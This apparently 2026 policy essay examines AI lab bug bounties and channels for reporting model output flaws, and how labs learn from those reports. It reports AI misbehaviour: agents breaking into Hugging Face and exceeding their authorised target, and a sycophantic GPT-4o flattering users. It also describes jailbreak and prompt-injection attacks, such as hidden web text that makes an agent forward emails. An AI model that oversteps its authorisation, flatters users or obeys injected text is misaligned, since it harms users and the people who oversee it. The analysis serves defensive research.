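
For most of the other companies, Wan and colleagues published only a combined score for seven indicators on monitoring after release, including these three. IBM earned all seven points. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned six, so it earned at least two of the three. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The zero for xAI is hard to interpret, because OpenAI earned its point with a security programme and xAI now has a paid one on HackerOne. The scorers may have looked before xAI's programme met their rule, or may have missed it.

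Longpre and colleagues found that three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form is the shortest, with seven fields. The longest, with 53, is run by MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Longer forms give the recipient more information but probably put some reporters off.

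The survey's most useful finding for output flaws is a difference between OpenAI's two forms, which a single score per company would hide. The survey credits the security form with both coordination and public disclosure, but the content form with neither. The content form also covers fewer kinds of information than any other system in the survey. The person with the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would probably end up using the content form, the weaker of the two channels.

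The survey also found that most systems collect little more than a model's name. Developers said they also need the version, how the reporter accessed the model, and the reporter's location. If a flaw appears a fifth of the time, a lab that tests the wrong version may see a different rate and conclude that the reporter was mistaken.

Some of these findings are older than others. The researchers last opened Anthropic's form in July 2025, OpenAI's security form in September 2025, and Google's form and OpenAI's content form in January 2026. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty opened in March 2026, too late to be included. The researchers also left out Anthropic's invitation-only jailbreak programme and did not cover Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

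### Why Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places

The bounty point was one of only two points out of 100 that OpenAI earned and Anthropic didn't. The institute had reached the opposite view. The difference could come from whether the programme was public, whether it covered the model, or when the raters looked.

The scorers required a bounty to be public, and they said they gave Anthropic a zero because the terms of its jailbreak bounty weren't. They knew the bounty existed, since their evidence for the indicator quotes Anthropic's announcement of it. They also noted that it was still running and covered Claude Opus 4, one of the models they were assessing. Anthropic had announced what it was looking for and the most it would pay, but outsiders couldn't read the full rules. This didn't matter to the institute, whose definition doesn't require a programme to be public.

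OpenAI's point is harder to justify. The company told the scorers that its bounty covered problems such as authentication flaws and exposed data in ChatGPT and other services, and that jailbreaks and hallucinations were out of scope. In their note, the scorers credit OpenAI with publishing a scope, a list of exclusions and a set of rewards, but they don't address whether the model was in scope.

The generous reading has some support, because ChatGPT can't be separated neatly from the model inside it and the scoring rule gives data leaks as one example of what a bounty might cover. But the rule's other example is prompt bypasses, and its sample answer describes a company that pays for ways around its content filters. OpenAI excluded much the same thing. A strict reading would have given neither company the point on the evidence they supplied, because Anthropic kept the terms of its model bounty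 private and OpenAI's public terms excluded most of what the model says. OpenAI could also have earned the point by stating that it had no AI bug bounty.

Timing doesn't explain why the institute left OpenAI's security bounty off its July 2025 list, because the bounty had been open since April 2023. The institute presumably left it out because it excluded model behaviour, which is consistent with the definition. But the institute did list Meta's privacy and security bounties, with a note about their limits, and a similar note for OpenAI would have spared readers some confusion. Perhaps the institute treated them differently because Meta's bounties covered attacks that extract training data from the model itself.

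Timing probably explains why the institute found no OpenAI bounty for jailbreaks. OpenAI announced its first biology bounty, for ChatGPT agent, only on 17 July 2025, and the one for GPT-5 later that year. Neither would have helped OpenAI much in the Transparency Index, because participants had to be accepted first and the index assessed a different model, o3.

The disagreement might disappear if the academics scored both companies again today. Anthropic now publishes the rules of its security bounty on HackerOne, including a requirement that reports contain reproducible steps. If the academics treated this bounty as they treated OpenAI's in 2025, Anthropic would probably earn the point. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, so Anthropic's score would rise without any change in how it handles output flaws. OpenAI would keep its point, which the Safety Bug Bounty now better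 justifies.

The institute's 2025 entries are therefore the better guide to whether a lab pays for reports of bad outputs. The Transparency Index is more useful for finding out whether a researcher can read the rules before applying. It also gives the scoring rule, the company's evidence and a short reason for each score, so readers can work out what happened here and disagree with the result.

### How much a bounty affects a grade

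Readers can learn almost nothing about a company's bounty from its overall position in either rating. In the Transparency Index, the bounty is worth one point in 100. In the Safety Index, its weight varies by expert. As a rough estimate, if an expert weighted the six risk assessment indicators equally, the bounty would count for a sixth of that domain, and for 1/36 of the overall score, which the institute calculates by averaging six domains. Improving the bounty from an F (0 points) to an A (4 points) would then raise the overall score by about 0.11. For comparison, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 in July 2026.

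A lab's domain grades can also fall while its bounties expand. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December with evidence up to 8 November, gave OpenAI a B for risk assessment. By July 2026 the grade was a C+, although OpenAI had opened the Safety Bug Bounty and a new biology bounty in the meantime. Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount. The panel's membership changed slightly between the editions and the experts were judging much more than bounties, so OpenAI's drop isn't evidence that they thought its new programmes were bad.

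The written comments can be more informative than the grades, but they need checking too. In December the institute recommended that DeepSeek set up and publish a bug bounty. In July 2026 its list of recent progress credited Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", though a year earlier it had described Meta's bounties as restricted to privacy and security. Both could be right if Meta widened its programme in between, but the summary doesn't name a programme or describe what it pays for. I would check Meta's current rules before filling in its column in the earlier coverage table.

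The same summary credits OpenAI with strong external testing but doesn't mention a bounty. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had been open to the public for ten weeks when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it wasn't too new to include. Someone who read only the summary could think Meta had a bounty for dangerous model behaviour and OpenAI didn't.

### What happens after a report arrives

If two labs published identical bounty rules and each received a hundred valid reports, their bounties would look the same in all three comparisons, even if one lab fixed every flaw and the other fixed none.

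The Transparency Index comes closest to covering how labs handle reports, because its disclosure indicator concerns the process that follows a submission. In the answer Stanford CRFM quotes, OpenAI says its security team assesses the finding, works with the reporter while a fix goes out, and authorises publication once the issue is resolved. The process is sensible, and OpenAI earned the point for describing it, but the scorers didn't check whether any particular report had gone through it.

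A company can earn a point for stating a timeline even if the timeline is vague. For a neighbouring indicator on security incidents, companies have to state how quickly they respond to reports. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic's evidence included a commitment to acknowledge reports within three business days, but also a statement that it promised no response time beyond "promptly". Anthropic still received the point, and the three-day commitment covered only acknowledging a report, not fixing the problem.

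Another indicator in the group, on user feedback, would give outsiders more information. It requires a company to explain how users can send feedback and to publish a summary of their complaints. OpenAI said it publishes no such summary, Anthropic said it was unable to provide one, and both scored zero. At least one company met the requirement, since IBM received full marks for the group. Such a summary could show whether complaints about medical advice, for example, were common, but not what the company had done about them.

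In July 2026, the institute added an indicator on how companies respond to major safety incidents. This is an improvement, but the indicator covers only publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm. A lab that quietly ignored a warning would escape notice until the flaw hurt someone and the case became public. The institute also says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

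Longpre and colleagues record whether a recipient coordinates with other organisations, and they credit the security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with doing so. They found little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors, so the entries probably reflect what recipients say they may do with a report more than what they usually do. They leave it to future work to measure whether better forms lead to more reports, faster triage or better coordination.

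## Judging the terms offered to people who report

A lab can only learn from a flaw if someone decides reporting it is worth the trouble. That person needs to know what they may test, whether the lab could sue or ban them, who decides the payment, how much proof the lab wants, and whether they can publish afterwards. The table describes what each term looks like when it is good, weak or missing.

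| Term | Good | Weak | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone, or anyone who meets published criteria | Applicants the lab selects by criteria it keeps private | No stated rule |
| Model access | Free use of the current model with its live filters | Ordinary access at the reporter's expense | No way to tell which version is in use |
| Legal protection | A promise not to sue that covers model testing | A promise that covers only software testing | No promise |
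| Account bans | A research account or a written exemption from usage rules | Advice to use a spare account | No mention |
| Payment | Published amounts and criteria, with reasons for each decision | A maximum, with the rest at the lab's discretion | No stated amount |
| Standard of proof | A success rate that depends on severity, with a stated number of attempts | One fixed rate for everything | No stated standard |
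| Publication | A right to publish after a fixed period, minus dangerous details | Publication only with the lab's consent | No stated rule |

A missing term isn't always worse than a weak one. Someone who emails a lab without signing anything may have no legal protection, but they also haven't promised to keep quiet.

### Who may take part, and with what access

Google's general bounty is open to almost anyone. A February 2025 copy of its rules rules out payment only for people under sanctions or in certain places, including Russia. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is also public, but the biology programmes are much more selective. For its GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and invites successful applicants through HackerOne.

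Some vetting makes sense here because participants receive a set of harmful biological questions, and a successful attempt produces material the filters are meant to block. But requiring a track record excludes people who could build one only by taking part. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests letting newcomers demonstrate their methods under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in a test environment without sensitive information. A lab could then judge applicants by their work.

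Anthropic has the best published terms on access. It gives participants a free copy of its latest model, which saves them money when they need 40 answers to each of several questions. They may use it only for authorised testing, but that can include requests that might get an ordinary account banned. A model may behave differently inside a consumer app that adds its own instructions, so a flaw found in one may not appear in the other. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 round named the product to test but didn't mention free use of it.

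### Lawsuits and account bans

Testing a chatbot for dangerous answers often means asking for things its usage rules forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

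People who test AI models may also lack protection under US law. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A person who gets a chatbot to give bad medical advice hasn't broken into anything, so it's unclear whether their work counts as security research.

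HackerOne (2026) published a template safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims. The exemptions are especially useful for research on output flaws, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing the researcher's account. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests an agent connected to another firm's email service would still need to check that firm's rules.

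OpenAI's written protection goes further than Anthropic's. The Transparency Index found it unclear on model issues, but a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's security bounty rules extends safe harbour to "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy", even though that program doesn't pay for such reports. The policy also overrides any other agreement that conflicts with it, which should help a tester accused of breaking the usage rules. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with some additions, so the protection probably applies there too. An explicit promise not to ban good-faith testers would be stronger.

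Anthropic's safe harbour excludes model testing, so it doesn't protect someone who tests Claude from an ordinary account and emails the results to the user-safety mailbox. HackerOne's listing for Anthropic's old disclosure programme, which closed to new reports in May 2026, had the same gap. It included HackerOne's safe harbour for conventional security research, but the field for the AI version was empty. Anthropic has since moved reporters to its public bounty, whose listing may differ.

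Google is the most candid about bans. It recommends creating an account only for testing because it "cannot guarantee" that researchers will regain access to an account it disables. This advice is useful but offers weak protection, since a tester who follows it can still lose the account halfway through a study. In the same rules, Google requires testing to stay within the law and doesn't promise to refrain from legal action.

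### Payment and who decides it

All three companies keep the final say over rewards, so it matters what limits their discretion. Google publishes a table of amounts for security flaws, with worked examples, and its panel will reconsider an amount if it receives new information. A report earns one and a half times the standard amount if it proposes a mitigation and analyses the root cause well enough to help find variants of the flaw, while a poor report earns half. A similar bonus would suit output flaws, because a lab that blocks one wording may leave the underlying weakness in place.

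Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It applies its "sole criteria and discretion" and keeps the grading rubric internal. It has a good reason to keep model answers about biology private, but it could publish the number of questions, the weight of each criterion and rough payment bands.

In its GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five questions and said it might give smaller awards for partial successes. The criterion was clearer than Anthropic's, but reserving the main prize for the first success discourages people who expect to come second, even though a second jailbreak that works differently may teach the lab just as much.

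The Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500. SecurityWeek reports that the maximum goes to consistently reproducible, high-severity flaws submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them. Under its security rules, OpenAI promises a detailed explanation to researchers whose reports it downgrades, which is a modest but useful check on its discretion.

Labs can also reward people with public credit. OpenAI offers to credit people who report security vulnerabilities by naming them in its published advisories, but this policy doesn't cover flaws in model behaviour.

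### How often a flaw must work

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Hidden text on a web page that makes an agent forward its user's emails in 10% of attempts would not qualify. But an attacker who tries 20 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if the attempts are independent. If a thousand people's agents each read the page once, about a hundred would forward their users' emails.

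The same arithmetic also shows why a lab might want a high bar:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Each attempt to confirm a flaw in an agent may require a fresh account, a prepared web page and someone to check what the agent did. Confirming a flaw that appears in 10% of attempts takes about six times as many attempts as confirming one that appears in 50%, and the lab has to do the same work for reports that turn out to be wrong.

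Treating repeated attempts as independent is also an assumption. An injection might always work on one in ten users, because of how they word their requests, and never on anyone else. Twenty attempts against the same user would then be no better than one, although the expected number of victims among a thousand users would still be about a hundred. A good report therefore includes results for different user requests as well as repeated attempts.

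Chance is a bigger problem in reports of bad answers than in reports of hijacked agents. An agent almost never forwards someone's emails to a stranger by accident, so even one logged success is strong evidence of a flaw. Chatbots make mistakes often. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice 5% of the time however a question is worded, and a reporter tries 100 wordings ten times each. There is about a 69% chance that at least one wording will fail three or more times out of ten. The reporter could in good faith submit that wording as a flaw with a failure rate of at least 30%, even though it is no worse than the other 99.

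The remedy is to choose the wording first, then test it on fresh attempts and report every result. A lab could help by giving reporters a test account that logs every attempt, as the DEF CON software did.

A fixed threshold also gives unreliable decisions unless the lab states how many attempts it will make. If OpenAI tried an injection ten times and required five successes, an injection that truly works 40% of the time would pass in about 37% of tests, while one that works 60% of the time would fail in about 17%. OpenAI's announcement gives the 50% figure but not the number of attempts.

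OpenAI's full rules may be more flexible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes them as accepting high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result isn't "a one-off fluke". It's unclear whether this exception overrides the 50% rule for prompt injection. Someone who finds a serious flaw that works only 10% of the time should probably submit it anyway, with a complete log of attempts.

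The essay calls the 50% bar far too high and suggests that a single success might be enough, since a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. This argument is good when an answer could do severe and lasting harm, but much weaker for everyday mistakes, which a lab already knows its model makes.

It would be better to lower the required rate as the possible harm rises. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that could support such a rule. When it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and proposed rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic can raise the rating if a single output is severe enough, such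 as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is unreliable.

The draft doesn't link these ratings to payments, but a lab could. It might require a 50% success rate for minor harms, 10% for serious ones, and a single logged success for the most serious.

### The right to publish

Anthropic requires everyone in its jailbreak programme to sign an NDA. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the test questions, filters or models without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's similarly strict terms for the GPT-5.5 biology round put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

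Both companies are more open about security flaws. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", but it also tells them to wait for its written notice before publishing and sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI requires confidentiality until its security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Researchers can plan around that target, but it doesn't give them the right to publish if OpenAI misses it.

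Google lets researchers decide when to publish. It promises to respond promptly and fix bugs in a sensible time, and asks for "a reasonable advance notice" in return. Someone who publishes too soon will usually lose the reward, although Google considers exceptions. These are Google's general security rules, so they don't establish what happens to a jailbreak reported through a feedback button.

The case for secrecy is strongest in biology. A published jailbreak could give people without much skill a way to get dangerous instructions, and nobody could withdraw it. Even after a lab fixes its model, the jailbreak may be dangerous, because the same method might work on another company's model or, with small changes, on the fixed one. Anthropic's draft cyber scale similarly gives a public technique the highest score for discoverability and gives zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

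But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the lab's account of the fix and can leave other labs exposed. Read literally, the NDA for Anthropic's jailbreak programme would stop a participant from privately warning OpenAI that the same method works on its model, unless Anthropic agreed. In its security policy, however, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities to other companies. The jailbreak programme should allow such reports too, since a confidential warning to another affected lab carries far less risk than a public post.

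A lab could also allow publication by default after 90 days, with extensions if it explains why the danger remains. For biological jailbreaks, participants could publish a redacted report with the date, the model version, the general type of weakness, the number of attempts and the success rates before and after the fix. The prompts and answers would stay private. Even a general description may help an expert rediscover the method, so a trusted outside reviewer might need to check the draft first.

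None of this justifies an NDA for every output flaw. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, publishing the question and answer would help attackers very little and might warn patients. The lab may need a few weeks to confirm the report and change the product, but after that it has no comparable reason to keep the flaw secret.

### What puts people off

The best evidence on reporters' motives comes from conventional security. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They converted the ratings into "worth" scores, where the chance that a hunter puts one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

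Slow or missing replies were the biggest problem, with a score of 0.130. Disappointment with the response, such as a lower reward than expected, came next at 0.120. Restrictive disclosure rules scored only 0.041. Under the model, a hunter would therefore rate slow or missing replies as a greater problem than restrictive disclosure rules about 76% of the time (0.130 ÷ (0.130 + 0.041)). Two interviewees said they might not report potential bugs, to avoid arguments over scope.

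Money was the most important benefit to hunters, and learning came second, well ahead of reputation. Disclosure rules scored low, as hunters cared little whether a particular programme allowed publication. But they valued reading other people's reports, and 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from them. Each programme can therefore keep its reports secret without losing many participants, though hunters as a group would be worse off if every programme did so.

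Few hunters listed legal protection unprompted, and fear of legal threats ranked near the bottom of the challenges. But when asked to rate safe harbour, hunters placed it fifth among 15 factors in choosing a programme. Sixteen interviewees called programmes without it risky, and six said they wouldn't consider one. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters may take safe harbour for granted until it is absent.

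The findings on communication probably apply to output flaws too, and may understate the problem. Bug hunters already argue with companies over the severity of software flaws. Someone reporting dangerous advice from a model may also have to argue about whether the answer was wrong, how often it occurs and whether it breaches a policy. Quick updates and written reasons would help, and they cost a lab less than large rewards.

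The low rankings for publication and legal threats are less likely to carry over. Academics studying AI often need to publish, so an NDA that a professional hunter would accept could rule out their work. They may also worry more about bans, because testing outputs can break usage rules even when it involves nobody else's data. In their consultations, Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were often unaware of the reporting channels and unclear about the rules on anonymity and publication. The consultations didn't measure how many reports this confusion prevents.

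Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that the hunter surveys also missed people who wanted to take part but never managed to. For output flaws, that group could include most potential reporters. A patient who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot has probably never used HackerOne and may care more about getting the chatbot fixed than about a reward. A short form that accepts the whole conversation and leads to a reply may matter more to that patient than a $35,000 maximum reward.

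## What it means for a lab to learn from a report

Nearly everything that matters after a report arrives happens inside the lab. Suppose the person with the medical finding has sent in all 40 chatbot answers, eight of them dangerous, along with the date and the model's version. A lab that takes the report seriously will go through about nine stages, each of which leaves some record.

### From receipt to notice

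| Stage | Record it leaves | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Acknowledgement and reference number | Lab and reporter |
| Triage | Decision to accept, redirect or reject | Lab, and the reporter if the lab replies |
| Reproduction | Logs of repeated attempts and a failure rate | Lab |
| Severity rating | Score and reasons | Lab; the reporter may see only the payment |
| Search for the cause | Internal analysis | Lab, and the public after some large failures |
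| Mitigation | Changed filter, model, instructions, product or account | Lab; users may notice different behaviour |
| Test for side effects | Rate of wrongly refused requests, running costs | Lab, and the public if the lab reports them |
| Addition to a permanent test set | New test cases and later scores | Lab, and the public if the lab reports them |
| Notice | Messages to the reporter and other affected labs | Recipients |

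Triage can take up a lot of staff time. At the DEF CON contest, McGregor and colleagues treated each of the 200 reports as a small scientific argument, and gave it a full review only if it passed some quicker checks. They sent most reports back at the first check. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only two of the 12 forms in that survey include a question about this.

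Reproducing the flaw takes many attempts on the same version, and it also protects the lab from mistaken reports. When the DEF CON judges spot-checked the logs, they found several submissions whose arguments didn't match their data.

People who know the subject, in this case clinicians, need to assign the severity rating. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to judge reports about a use it supports should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Hiring clinicians is probably more realistic for a lab that promotes its chatbot for health questions.

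The cause might be a gap in the training data, a reward that favours confident answers, or a badly set filter. A lab that doesn't look for the cause has to guess which mitigation to use. A filter is quick to add. The lab can also change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) within hours, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such changes affect outputs less than further training does. Retraining takes longer but may work for many more wordings of a prompt. Banning accounts works against people who misuse a model, but it doesn't help here because the patient has done nothing wrong.

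The lab should measure the side effects of any change it makes as well as the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones.

The permanent test set helps keep old problems from returning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Users' complaints can also end up in tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because each one made more claims. The second figure would matter more to a patient who acts on a whole answer.

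Even tests meant to be permanent can be retired. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models do so well on them. This saves effort, but the retired tests would no longer catch a regression in a later model.

The reporter often has to notify other labs. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a security flaw that affected many AI services, which the researchers began reporting to 28 providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had put fixes in place. Other providers declined to do so, giving various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups. This flaw had a clear technical description, so a reporter with a disputed finding about medical advice might well get a poorer response.

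### Three levels of learning

At the first level, the model now gives safe answers to the questions in the report. At the second level, it also answers variants safely, such as when a patient words the question differently or asks about a similar drug. At the third level, the lab changes the test, policy or decision that let the flaw through. It might find that its medical tests used only neatly worded exam questions, or that its release rules let a model launch regardless of how it scored on them.

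Adding the reported questions to a test set will catch the same flaw if it returns, but the next unfamiliar flaw could get through in the same way, so this doesn't amount to the third level.

OpenAI's response to a break-in shows that evidence of learning can be stronger at one level than at another. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A score of zero on a test modelled on a known incident is good evidence of learning at the first level and weaker evidence of learning at the second. OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and evaluations, which is learning at the third level.

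A lab can reach the first level in an afternoon because one engineer can add an instruction or a filter rule. Reaching the third level requires someone with authority over releases to accept that an earlier decision was wrong, and perhaps to delay later launches. The report is little help with this because it contains evidence of the failure but not of why the lab's tests missed it. Once the model stops producing the reported output, the lab can close the ticket, the reporter may be satisfied, and nobody outside the lab is likely to ask about the tests.

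Labs also have uneven incentives. Vendors disagree about harmful outputs, but they consistently accept reports of model extraction (ways to copy a model). Piao and colleagues think this is probably because the vendors' own intellectual property is at risk.

### When a lab can reasonably decline to fix a flaw

Sometimes the lab's policy allows the behaviour. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, but OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A reporter could still argue that the policy is wrong, but retraining the model to pass a mistaken test would have made it a worse translator.

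A lab can also decline to fix a flaw because the available fix would do more harm. Suppose a chatbot gets a million medical questions a day, 1,000 of them risky, and answers 200 of the risky ones dangerously. A filter that caught all 200 dangerous answers but wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 useful answers, or 50 for every dangerous one. If the bad advice would at worst prolong a rash, the lab could reasonably reject the filter. If it could cause a fatal overdose, the filter might be worth using, but the lab should first look for a narrower fix, such as a referral shown only with the risky questions.

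A single bad answer may also fall within an error rate the lab has already measured and disclosed. In that case it makes sense to keep the report and look for a pattern.

In all these cases, the lab needs to have tried to reproduce the flaw, and it should tell the reporter why it won't fix it. Without a reason, an outsider can't tell a considered refusal from neglect. A refusal is also harder to defend when competitors have fixed the same flaw, as happened with Whisper Leak.

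### DEF CON 2024: changed documentation

The DEF CON judges ruled on whether a report was significant, had enough evidence, and contradicted OLMo's model card. One participant, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. According to the card, the model supported all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. The panel changed the card to rule out this use, and anyone can compare the versions from before and after the event.

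McGregor and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the chance of responsible users repeating two earlier incidents, in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had invented. That seems optimistic, because editing the card didn't change the model and helps only people who read the card and follow it. The Allen Institute had also already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants hadn't seen, so the panel was partly making the card consistent with that document.

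The evidence therefore supports only a narrow form of the third level, a changed policy, and neither of the first two. McGregor and colleagues say that the reports, which included jailbreaks the safety programme hadn't accounted for, will benefit the next versions of OLMo and its safety filter, but they give no failure rates from a later model. The organisers also deliberately made the card's claims unachievable so that participants would have something to disprove. A company would probably find it harder to withdraw a claim that helps sell its product.

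### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's case has the best measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of outside testing. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

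Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone could attack the same system. It therefore did not attempt even the first level during the test, which is reasonable for an experiment. It did correct its handling of reports. The automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, so staff fixed the errors and regraded two participants who had stopped one question short. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results.

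Anthropic promised to use the findings in later versions. After its May bounty, it moved participants into a new programme to keep testing the classifiers, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and that further testing showed it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. The new design judges each answer in the context of the conversation.

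Cunningham and colleagues count a flaw as high-risk if one method gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The figures for the final system come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*:

| System | High-risk flaws | Test queries | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| First redesign | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
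| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The rates fall, but the counts are small. If the earlier and final systems were equally weak and every query had the same chance of exposing a flaw, the final system would do at least this well by luck about 15% of the time. The tests also differed, because Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through the series, and the earlier design and the first redesign guarded different Claude models.

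Skilled testers outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic had found none for the final system when it published its results. Variants seem to have become rarer and harder to find, which moderately supports the second level.

There is also some evidence for the third level, because Anthropic abandoned the design decision that had let the flaws through. It is less clear how much the public test contributed to that change. Cunningham and colleagues credit "additional adversarial testing" and don't trace the redesign to the February winners. A connection is likely, because some of the methods Anthropic listed after the public test belong to the same broad class as the weaknesses Cunningham and colleagues describe. Outsiders will probably not learn much more from later participants, because Anthropic's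 current programme requires an NDA.

The account of side effects is unusually complete. The first redesign cost 50% more to run than the earlier system, so Anthropic kept working on it. The final system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the version in the public test. It refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, while the older version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

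### OpenAI and the government institutes, 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers reports from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which could browse and act on a user's behalf. CAISI staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the vulnerabilities, but after more work they combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A triage team that rated the vulnerabilities before that work was done might have given them low priority.

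OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That is good evidence for the first level, but OpenAI doesn't describe checking for similar combinations or changing its own tests. The flaws were also partly conventional software vulnerabilities, so output flaws may not be fixed as quickly.

The UK institute's work is closer to reporting an output flaw. From May 2025 its staff looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing products, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. The two teams met roughly weekly. After each round OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system on a set of the jailbreaks the institute had found.

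Repeated attacks on the changed system are the right kind of evidence for the second level. By OpenAI's account, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. But OpenAI publishes no success rates from before and after the changes. The institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both welcomed OpenAI's account and directed readers to it, and NIST referred to "concrete security improvements". Neither supplied measurements, but both knew the work first-hand and would probably not have endorsed an account they thought was wrong.

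The evidence for the third level is thin. OpenAI made the collaboration ongoing instead of tying it to a single launch, but it doesn't examine why its own testing had missed the flaws. The institute may have found them partly because of its access. It could use unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitors, and OpenAI switched off its account bans for the testers. The person with the medical finding would have neither this access nor a weekly meeting, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats reports from the public.

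### The GPT-4o update, spring 2025

The clearest evidence for the third level comes from a failure that nobody reported through a bounty. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

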